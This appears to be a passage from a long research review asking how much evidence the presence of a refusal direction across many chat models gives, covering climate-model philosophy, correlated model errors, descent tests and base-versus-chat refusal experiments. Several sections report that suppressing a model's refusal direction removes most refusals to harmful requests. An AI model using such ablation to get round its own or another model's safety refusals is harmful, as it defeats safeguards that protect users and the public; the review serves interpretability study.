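Philosophers have argued for years about how much evidence agreement among climate models provides. The idea that such agreement counts as evidence goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He suggested studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications, and trusting the results they share.

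Wendy Parker made the best-known case for doubt in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She asked when agreement among models about the future climate would justify much more confidence. It would if the group probably included at least one adequate model, because whatever all the models agreed on would then probably be right. It could also do so if the models were like a jury whose members decide independently. If eleven such jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, but eleven copies of one juror are right only 60 per cent. Parker concluded that climate scientists could not show that their models met such conditions. She claimed only that nobody knows how much a model's result counts in favour of a prediction, not that it counts against one.

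The worked example partly supports her. Agreement among the twelve same-recipe models does not help distinguish the recipe from the objective. It raises the probability of the objective from 0.3 to 0.5, but only by eliminating the quirk, and two models are enough for nearly all of that increase. A researcher who followed Parker's advice to sample models exhaustively, or else to choose ones that give results as different as possible, would look for the model with a different recipe much sooner.

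Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends robustness. Parker asks whether a prediction is true, while Lloyd mainly asks whether the models have the right cause. Lloyd's example is a set of fourteen climate models that share what Lloyd calls a causal core, the warming effect of greenhouse gases. They represent clouds, oceans and other processes differently, and observations give some support to each version. In 58 simulations, the models reproduced the warming of the twentieth century. Lloyd argues that repeated success across these differences supports the core, which laboratory experiments on greenhouse gases support independently. The models do not need to be as independent as separate measurements would, since they are supposed to share the core.

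Lloyd also describes nineteen simulations from five models that included only natural causes, such as volcanoes. These agreed with each other too, but their temperatures were too low. They are particularly important because they show what happens without the supposed cause.

The refusal study provides the first half of the evidence Lloyd describes. Its thirteen models differ in size, vocabulary and template but all have a refusal direction, so something they share probably produces it. Lloyd's reasoning supports whichever shared ingredient is the cause but doesn't identify it. The equivalent of the natural-causes simulations would be language models that lack one of the shared ingredients.

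Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, argues that Parker and Lloyd do not really disagree. If several models predict that a candidate will win an election, their agreement is unremarkable when all of them rely on the economy and differ only in how much weight they give to recent growth. Agreement between a model based on the economy, one based on personal popularity and one based on policies would be much more convincing. Variety alone is not enough to predict later elections, because researchers also need to know which of these causes matter. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether Meta's next chat model will have a refusal direction can reasonably rely on the thirteen results, but one who wants to know which part of training produces the direction needs models that differ in that part.

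In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier challenges the assumption that agreement between models is weak evidence unless the models are independent. One can compare the claim that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C with the claim that the warming would fall outside that range. A model result within the range favours the first claim unless the model answers such yes-or-no questions less reliably than a coin flip. Climate models omit some processes and simplify others, but Dethier argues that this makes them imprecise, not worse than a coin flip.

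In Dethier's example, ten models agree. Each is 1.5 times as likely to give its result if the claim is true as if it is false, which is very weak evidence. If the models were independent, their combined evidence would favour the claim by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. Dethier then assumes that the claim's falsity explains the agreement five times as well as its truth does, perhaps because the models share an error. This reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1, so someone who began at even odds should still be more than 90 per cent confident in the claim.

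Dethier describes these assumptions as too pessimistic, if anything, but dividing by five is quite generous. If the ten models were exact copies, their results would count as one, and the odds should be 1.5 to 1, which means dividing 58 by about 38. Odds of 12 to 1 are roughly what six independent models would give, so Dethier's example in effect treats the ten models as worth six. By the effective sample size formula, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07. If the ten models were worth two, the odds would be 2.25 to 1, and someone who began undecided should be only 69 per cent confident. Dethier is right that even closely related models can add some support, but his figure of 90 per cent holds only if they are fairly independent.

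The worked example supports Dethier on the quirk. Two same-recipe models make it very unlikely, even though their training is far from independent. His argument does not apply to the choice between the recipe and the objective, because it requires each result to favour one explanation at least slightly. Each same-recipe result is equally likely under both, so combining the results leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

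His reasoning does show how much the example depends on that exact equality. Suppose the chance of finding the direction in a same-recipe model were 0.95 if the recipe caused it and 0.90 if the objective did. Twelve agreeing models would then favour the recipe by 1.9 to 1, and the probability of the objective would fall to 0.34. If the two chances were reversed, it would rise to 0.66. Nobody knows these chances to within five percentage points, so a conclusion that depends on such a small difference compounded over twelve models deserves little trust.

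Dethier concludes that agreement among models cannot by itself show whether to prefer a range or a wider one that contains it. Models that agree on a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, for example, also agree on 1 to 5 °C. The same problem applies to claims about refusal in language models. The claim that every chat model that learns from human feedback has a refusal direction implies the narrower claim that every chat model with today's usual recipe has one. The thirteen results are consistent with both claims, so their agreement cannot show that the broader one is right.

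### Where the comparison with language models fails

Climate models all describe the same thing, the Earth's climate, and they can all be wrong about it together. A chat model's refusal direction is, apart from measurement error, a fact about that model rather than an estimate of something else, and we are uncertain whether other models have one. Parker's worry about shared error therefore becomes a worry about an unrepresentative sample, which is closer to Galton's objection. Dethier's defence of climate models also loses some of its force, because it relies on how well scientists have tested the models against observations. Those tests measure each model's accuracy, whereas the doubt about refusal concerns models that nobody has examined.

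Language model researchers can train a base model with a different recipe, whereas anthropologists cannot rerun the history of a people with a different ancestor. In the worked example, the model with a different recipe provides most of the evidence for the objective. A researcher who cannot find such a model may be able to train one.

The ancestry of chat models is also harder to draw as a tree. Most species have a single parent species, and Jäger's methods place each language on one branch, but a chat model can combine Meta's weights, OpenAI's example answers and Anthropic's preference data. Its family therefore depends on which of these a researcher traces. The correlation between two models would also depend on the trait being compared, since a shared teacher mainly affects wording and a shared base mainly affects internal structure.

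Kuma and colleagues could trace the ancestry of climate models through published literature, but most developers of leading chat models do not publish their post-training data. Annan and Hargreaves define two results as independent for a given researcher if, once the quantity of interest is known, learning one result would not change how that researcher predicts the other. By this definition, a researcher who does not know that two developers trained on the same chatbot's answers will treat their models as independent evidence, so secrecy tends to make a replication look stronger than it is. To estimate r without the developers' records, researchers have to look for signs of common ancestry in the models themselves.

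## Can the dependence between models be measured?

In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) warned linguists that language models are "not mutually independent systems", because many share web data and newer ones learn from text that older ones produced. Milička expected that claims about all language models would have to rest on reasoning about how the models work, because tests on a few related models could not prove them. Other researchers have since tried to measure the dependence from models' answers and from their weights.

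### Shared wrong answers

A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer, because two models that are both right may have nothing in common except knowledge of the answer. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of four-option questions right and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A copy of this model would always give the same answer. An unrelated model of equal ability would match each right answer 90 per cent of the time, but would pick any particular wrong option only 3.3 per cent of the time. A shared right answer therefore favours copying by only 1.1 to 1, while a shared wrong answer favours it by 30 to 1.

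Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option. They used records from two public leaderboards, which both draw on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
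|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Models would agree by chance less often on the Hugging Face leaderboard than on Helm, because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and Helm's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. In the most extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

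They then estimated what makes some pairs agree more than others. Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that published this information. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors rose by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face.

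Kim and colleagues interpret the effect of accuracy as a sign that newer models are converging even when they look different. But accurate models could make the same errors without any connection, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, two unrelated models that both miss it will choose the same wrong option 54 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

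Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because models that know the right answer would be marked wrong together. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 per cent of four-option questions. Two unrelated models that each know 60 per cent of the answers would then give the same answer on about 36 per cent of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two that know 95 per cent, the figure would be about 89 per cent. Kim and colleagues' estimate of the developer effect is less affected, since they compared models of equal accuracy.

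Their third dataset has a related weakness. They had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job, rated 450 of them by hand, and measured how strongly the gaps between model and human ratings correlated from one model to another. The typical correlation was about 0.65, and having the same developer made no clear difference. But if a person rates one pairing too harshly, every model's gap for that pairing shifts in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, the gaps of two unrelated models would have a correlation of 0.5.

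The error rates can give a rough value of r for the effective sample size formula. On Helm, observed agreement is 40 per cent of the way from chance (33.3 per cent) to perfect agreement, which gives r = 0.4 and means thirteen models carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones. If tempting wrong options raise chance agreement to 54 per cent, r falls to 0.13 and the thirteen are equivalent to about 5. Both values of r describe mistakes on multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown that the way models handle refusal internally is equally correlated.

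### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

Open-ended requests have no wrong answers to compare, so researchers compare the answers' meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations. It covered more than 70 models, with 25 in the main analysis, and each model answered every request 50 times with settings that encourage variety. A separate OpenAI model turned each answer into a vector, and the team measured the cosine similarity between vectors.

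The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination by model-written text might be responsible, but they leave the cause to future work.

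Whether 0.71 to 0.82 is high depends on how similar two unrelated writers' answers would be. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only to give a sense of the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) criticises this comparison because such pairs usually answer different requests. Any two sensible writers answering the same request will share a topic, some vocabulary and a format.

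They built a stricter baseline from answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They identified these answers with a clustering algorithm for 50 requests and a language model's labels for 15. The typical similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with the labels.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two models' answers to one request have a similarity of 0.78, where identical answers would score 1. For each baseline, the table divides the distance from the baseline to 0.78 by the distance from the baseline to 1. The human figure is invented.

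| Baseline | Similarity | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated requests | 0.11 | 75% |
| Different ideas in answer to the same request | 0.71 | 24% |
| Two people answering the same request | 0.78 | 0% |

When the baseline is unrelated requests, the models look nearly interchangeable. Against the stricter baseline, they show a modest resemblance, which would need no explanation if it were found between two people.

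The reported effect is much smaller against the stricter baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold for convergence. The 61.2 per cent that Jiang and colleagues reported is still higher, but it comes from a test of how often each model repeats itself, which is weak evidence of whether different models resemble each other. The average score between different models, 0.71 to 0.82, is at most about 0.1 above the stricter baseline. This comparison is rough because the baseline comes from a smaller set of requests.

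The stricter baseline may be too strict because it consists of answers written by models, so any style that all chat models share raises the baseline as well as the result. If shared post-training taught every model the same tone, subtracting this baseline would remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to find. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle this without answers from people. They tried to collect some for three requests but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

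Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the models favour a few ideas. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of metaphors about time, rivers and weavers, but when Schaeffer's group relabelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river and only 3.3 per cent to weaving. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply reflect human habits. In a newer set of 15 models, asking for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, so a similarity measured with one wording may not hold for another.

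The count of eight models has no adequate baseline either. The count would be one if each model's answers were distinct from the others', and about 22 if the answers were unrelated to which model wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that the Hivemind exists, but they leave the question open.

### Is a model family one case?

The studies above measure resemblance in general knowledge and creative writing, while Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured it in refusal. They gave 21 open-weight models four collections of harmless and harmful prompts, and two of those models labelled each answer as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help. They conclude that refusal behaviour is more consistent within a model family than between families, and infer that post-training shapes it more than architecture does.

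The results support this better for Qwen than for Llama. The table shows how often each model refused harmless prompts in two of the collections. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ToxiGen contains statements about social groups.

| Model | Refused on OR-Bench | Refused on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 17.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 8.61% |
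| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 1.99% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.85% | 3.24% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.91% | 2.67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 3.32% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.17% | 2.58% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.32% | 3.43% |

Al Hasan and Biswas also tested whether the differences between families were large compared with those within them. For refusals of harmless prompts, the p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a contrast at least this strong about 7 times in 100. For harmful help, it was 0.14. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to the small number of generations in each family. Even a clear result would not show that post-training was responsible, since models in one family tend to share pretraining data and architecture too.

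Counting each model family once would lose little information for Qwen, at least in a study of how often models refuse harmless prompts. For Llama, it would merge models whose refusal rates differ by a factor of about 40. The result also depends on how the researcher defines a family. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 model started from Qwen weights, but it gave unsafe help on 29.71 per cent of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, compared with 0.16 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

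The audit has some bearing on what causes the refusal direction, although Al Hasan and Biswas did not look inside the models. Llama 3 8B refused harmless OR-Bench prompts about 14 times as often as Qwen 2.5 7B, so their developers evidently did not teach the same policy. Researchers have still found a refusal direction in both families, which makes a particular policy an unlikely cause. The training stages that developers share remain a possible cause.

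Al Hasan and Biswas used one Llama and one Qwen model as judges, because a judge may share the blind spots of the models it assesses. Kim and colleagues had found that a model grading other models' answers overrated the less accurate ones, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. In the refusal audit, the two judges ranked models almost identically on refusals of harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed much less on harmful help (0.36). The comparison of families is therefore more reliable for refusals than for harmful help.

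### Tests of descent

Researchers who have the weights can test directly whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them leaves the model's output unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order.

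Suppose a layer has four units. If model B is a fine-tuned copy of model A, the closest matches in B for A's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 should be B's units 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a rank correlation of 1 between the two orders. If B started from different random weights, the matches might be 3, 1, 4 and 2, which gives a correlation of 0. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, unrelated models have practically no chance of matching in the same order.

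Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama 2 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible, even though one of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The false alarm rate follows from the mathematics. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the test wrongly flags about 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, provided that training treats all units alike. A more flexible version also works on models with different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

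Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their training started from different random numbers, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Vicuna 1.1 descends from the first LLaMA and Vicuna 1.5 from Llama 2, so they are independent by this definition, although both learned to chat from conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B also count as unrelated, although Meta made both. Their test can help remove disguised copies from a sample, but it can't show that the remaining models have separate recipes.

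Tests that use only a model's outputs can detect shared data, but their designers usually count this as an error. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) treats two models as parent and child if their outputs are unusually similar. It lists independent models trained on similar datasets as a source of false alarms, and heavy modification after copying as a cause of missed cases. Some of these false alarms would interest someone investigating a shared recipe. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that, in a test on 176 models, this method found 146 of 160 true parent-and-child pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

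Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics to draw a family tree of 111 open and 45 closed models. They gave each model 128 short fragments of mathematical text, had it continue each one 32 times, and compared the first four characters of the continuations. The fragments play the part of genes and the continuations that of gene variants. Suppose one model continues a fragment with "then" 75 per cent of the time and "with" 25 per cent, and another does the reverse. Their similarity is

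(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.6.

An algorithm then turns the similarities over all fragments into a tree. For five Mistral descendants whose history was public, Yax and colleagues recovered the correct tree, though they put its root in the wrong place when the fragments were code. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom formed clear groups. Pythia, Falcon and Meta's OPT mixed with each other and with some GPT-3 models. Yax and colleagues point out that Pythia, Falcon and OPT all include models trained on versions of Common Crawl. This suggests that their method picks up shared data as well as shared weights. Yax and colleagues give no overall error rate. The method works less well on chat services, which wrap each fragment in a template that the researcher can't remove.

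Whether one model was trained on another's answers is a separate question. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that major AI providers have begun to deploy systems to detect such training. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train some models on a teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They then measure how well a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning to see which group it resembles. With a Qwen teacher and Llama suspects, the test detected every distilled model at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent.

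That result covers one teacher and one suspect design. The innocent comparison models were also trained on none of the teacher's text, whereas a real developer may have accidentally collected some of it from the web. Chen and Du do not establish where a model trained on that data would fall on their scale.

### Similar answers from different causes

Two models that complete "The capital of France is" with the same word may have a common ancestor, but any accurate model would give that answer, whatever its training. Other similarities could come from the training objective, since two base models trained on entirely different English books would still produce many of the same continuations. A researcher can't distinguish these causes from a shared recipe using the similarity score alone. Matching the prompts and comparing equally accurate models reduces the influence of shared facts, but neither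 removes the influence of the objective, which all the tested models share.

Similar outputs also don't prove similar internals. Suppose one model refuses any request that contains the word "bomb", and another refuses requests that it represents as dangerous. They would behave the same on a test of bomb recipes and cake recipes, but differently on a question about a bomb cyclone, a kind of storm. Conversely, closely related models can give different outputs, so comparing outputs can misidentify which models are related. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first LLaMA, which was trained independently, than to those of Code Llama, which was built from Llama 2.

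Kim and colleagues mention research that found consistent activations at similar depths in different networks. They suggest that this might explain why models share errors, but they did not test it.

A low overall similarity can also mislead. Refusals make up a small part of what a chat model writes, and developers have taught them with only a few thousand examples. All of a model's refusals could come from a rival, and the two models could still look unrelated on Yax and colleagues' fragments of mathematics and code. A researcher would have to compare the refusals themselves, including their wording and any shared mistakes on borderline requests, to estimate how much they depend on each other.

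## Do models without chat training refuse in the same way?

If base models already refuse harmful requests, and the same direction controls refusal in them, a shared post-training recipe cannot be the only reason so many chat models have a refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues examined this in an appendix. They took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured how closely the corresponding base model's activations matched it. The match was close for harmful instructions and poor for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that chat training repurposes an existing representation rather than creating the direction from scratch. They also wrote that base models do not refuse, since a base model given a question is likely to continue with another question.

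### Refusals in three base models

In 2024 Connor Kissane and three colleagues, one of whom had supervised Arditi's study, found that base models also refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, to three base models and a chat version of each. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. The chat version of LLaMA 1 was Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

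A base model needs some sign that the text is a conversation, so the team had to adapt the prompts. Qwen's base model worked with the template of its chat version. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the team changed the label on the reply from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. Vicuna's prompt opens with a description of a helpful and polite assistant. For LLaMA 1, the team removed this description and kept only the user and assistant labels, so that the base model could not take its behaviour from the description.

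They counted refusals with a phrase list, as Arditi and colleagues had, and also checked answers by hand. The list probably misses more refusals from base models than from chat models, because base models vary their wording more.

The base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models 90 per cent. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply claiming to be unable to help with any request. Many of the refusals by the Qwen and Gemma base models also read much like a chat model's.

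The team later learned that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B. But the rate varies a great deal. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B and other base models responded to malicious questions only by trying to answer them, producing meaningless tokens or starting lists. That conflicts with Qi and colleagues' result for Llama 2 7B. Differences in prompting may explain this, since Kissane's team warned that small edits to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. They advised against reading much into the exact rates.

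### Moving a direction from a chat model to its base

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so a direction found in one has a fair chance of representing the same thing in the other. Kissane's team extracted a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then applied both directions to the base models.

With a direction added, the base models refused over 88 per cent of the harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless everyday ones. In Qwen and Gemma, suppressing either direction removed most of the refusals that the base model produced on its own.

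These results suggest that chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism instead of creating one. Adding a direction changes the activations at one layer, and the base model's own later layers then produce the output. If that output is a refusal, those layers must already have connected the direction with refusing before chat training. This inference could be wrong, because a strong enough vector might simply make words like "sorry" more probable. The suppression test is better evidence because it shows that the base models relied on the direction when they refused without any intervention.

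### Moving a direction from a base model to its chat version

Du and colleagues mainly ran the transfer the other way, extracting directions from base models and applying them to the chat models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each chat model refused.

| Request and intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
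| Harmful, no intervention | 98 | 98 | 85 |
| Harmful, chat model's own direction suppressed | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful, base model's direction suppressed | 95 | 87 | 13 |
| Harmless, no intervention | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmless, chat model's own direction added | 100 | 75 | 68 |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 8 | 9 | 27 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This is right for Llama and Gemma but fits Qwen less well. In Qwen, suppressing the base model's direction reduced refusals from 85 to 13 per cent, almost as much as suppressing the chat model's own direction did. Adding the base direction to Qwen was less effective than suppressing it, but still worked better than in the other two models.

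Base and chat models may refuse by the same mechanism despite the failures in Llama and Gemma. Suppose that two numbers, a and b, describe an activation, that a tracks the topic of crime, and that both models refuse whenever b is greater than 2. In the base model, harmful requests exceed harmless ones by 4 in a and by 1 in b on average, so the extracted direction is (4, 1). In the chat model, the extracted direction is (1, 4). Adding the chat model's vector to a harmless request at (0, 0) raises b to 4, so either model refuses. Adding the base model's vector raises b only to 1, so neither model refuses. The vector therefore transfers from the chat model to the base model but not the other way, although both models use the same rule for refusing.

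A refusal direction is hard to find in a base model that seldom refuses, because the difference between its average activations mostly reflects how the requests differ in topic. The results are also compatible with a real change of mechanism, and the transfer tests alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Du and colleagues also took a refusal direction from a model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on Tülu 3 data and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Adding the direction made Meta's model refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests, and suppressing it reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests to 36 per cent. Meta's model does not descend from the Tülu model, although Du and colleagues treat the Tülu model as an intermediate stage between base and chat. The two share only a base model and whatever their developers' data have in common. The base model may therefore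 help determine the refusal direction, even when different developers do the chat training.

### LLaMA 1 and the arrival of ChatGPT

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included its refusals. LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because Meta collected its web text before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other sources, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of the mixture and probably contained few such refusals. OpenAI's customers were already using its earlier instruction-following models, but those models' output was almost certainly less common on the web than ChatGPT's later became.

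LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a tendency to refuse can arise without any text from ChatGPT. But its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations, which it may have picked up from ChatGPT.

The internal comparison was also less clear than for Qwen and Gemma. Adding either direction made LLaMA 1 refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. With the direction from its own activations, though, the model often said it did not understand the request or could not do it, which Kissane's team called an incompetent refusal. Suppressing the directions barely changed LLaMA 1's refusal rate. In Vicuna, suppressing the chat model's direction worked as usual, but suppressing the base model's direction did not.

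Kissane's team suggested that leaked ChatGPT transcripts might explain the difference. If the pretraining data for Qwen and Gemma contained many chatbot refusals, the models could have learned the chat-style mechanism before post-training, and chat training would only need to strengthen it. LLaMA 1's pretraining data contained few or no such refusals, so Vicuna had to learn a new way of refusing.

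They also offered a simpler explanation, that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model. It sometimes just repeated the instruction, and a model that understands requests poorly may refuse for muddled reasons. Better pretraining methods in newer models could also explain the difference. Results from one old model can't distinguish between these explanations, because LLaMA 1 differs from Qwen and Gemma in developer, pretraining text and age, and Vicuna's training differed from that of the other chat models.

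The team speculated that incompetent refusals might have their own direction, which a search using harmful requests would miss. Later work on chat models by Son and colleagues makes this plausible, because it found a component specific to ignorance refusals. If the team is right, the failed suppression in LLaMA 1 would show only that they had suppressed the wrong direction.

### Filtered and synthetic pretraining data

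Several readers doubted that Qwen and Gemma were base models in the ordinary sense. One pointed out that, according to the Qwen2 technical report, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Alibaba also added instruction data to help the model follow instructions. The reader suspected that Qwen 1.5 had similar data, though Alibaba had not published the details. Google reported that it filtered out unsafe text before pretraining Gemma 2. Kissane's team accepted the point and listed the lack of information about both models' pretraining as a limitation.

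Filtering the training data can make a model refuse more even if the developer adds no refusals. The data might include 30 web pages where someone asks how to do something dangerous. On 20 of them somebody explains how, and on 10 somebody declines. A model that predicts this text well will give a refusal a probability of about one third. If a safety filter deletes 15 of the pages with explanations, 10 of the remaining 15 pages contain a refusal, and the probability rises to about two thirds.

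The reader who raised filtering initially thought it explained the refusals better than ChatGPT contamination did, but withdrew the argument because LLaMA 1 also refuses. The reader still found it plausible that filtering and contamination explain why newer base models refuse more fluently.

Developers can also deliberately put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* describes a method that filters web text for safety, rewrites unsafe pages into safer accounts, adds synthetic refusals with moral reasoning, and marks the remaining harmful passages with a special token. The filter was a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and the synthetic data came to 100 billion tokens. The method reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. A base model trained this way has already learned a safety policy, shaped partly by GPT-4's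 labels, before post-training begins.

Later work strengthens the suspicion about Qwen. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports substantial refusal rates in Qwen's pretrained models and suggests that their pretraining data contains examples of aligned behaviour. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of base models and testing how well these reconstructed the activations of the chat versions. Reconstruction quality fell noticeably for Gemma and Llama but hardly at all for Qwen2.5. They attribute Qwen's result to the large amount of conversation data in its pretraining. If Qwen 1.5 was also pretrained on such data, that would explain why Du and colleagues could suppress refusals in its chat model with a direction from its base model.

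### A prompt that already names an assistant

Another objection concerns the labels in the prompt. One reader was not surprised that a base model would predict a refusal from a character called an assistant. Another added that a character called a henchman would probably refuse less often. On this view, the refusals show what the model has learned about assistants in text, and the model itself has no policy about harmful requests.

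Kissane's team also tested Pythia 12B, a base model whose pretraining data, the Pile, is public and predates ChatGPT. When the prompt had only user and assistant labels, the model refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the team added Vicuna's description of a helpful assistant to the start of the prompt, the model refused all of them, though in many cases it claimed to be unable to help. The team gave no refusal rate for harmless requests with the longer prompt, so Pythia may have been claiming to be unable to do almost anything.

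The Pythia result supports both sides. A base model can refuse without any filtered or synthetic chatbot text, but a single paragraph can raise its refusal rate from 13 to 100 per cent. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B Base, where small changes of wording could make the model refuse a harmless request or stop it from refusing an unsafe one.

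A sceptical reader asked why web text would lead a model to predict refusals, since people seldom refuse requests so explicitly in real life. Arthur Conmy, a member of Kissane's team, guessed that replies like "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how" are very common online. That would explain the incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia. It would also mean that pretraining on ordinary web text mostly teaches a model to predict refusals based on lack of knowledge, and that moral refusals come later, from chat training or from chatbot text.

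### What chat training adds

*Feature Drift* comes closer to explaining how chat training could reuse existing parts. Galichin and colleagues found that a base model's autoencoder could still describe the chat model's activations, though it left 7 to 9 per cent more of their variation unexplained. It worked reasonably well even for the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, but different features were active. They use "feature drift" to mean that fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses its existing features and seldom needs new ones.

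They then tested refusal in Gemma 2 2B. From the base model's dictionary of 65,536 features, they picked the 64 that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and separately the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features appeared in both sets. They used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then applied each approximation to the chat model.

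| Features chosen from | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests, direction suppressed | Refusals of harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

This evidence suggests that the base model has the parts of a refusal direction but does not use them when given a harmful request. If so, chat training connects them. This account conflicts with Kissane's finding that a larger Gemma 2 base model refuses through much the same direction as its chat version.

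Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Galichin and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, gave the base model only the instruction followed by a line break, while Kissane's team used prompts that included an assistant who might refuse. A base model could have a working refusal mechanism that activates only when the text looks like a conversation with an assistant, and the bare instruction would not reveal it.

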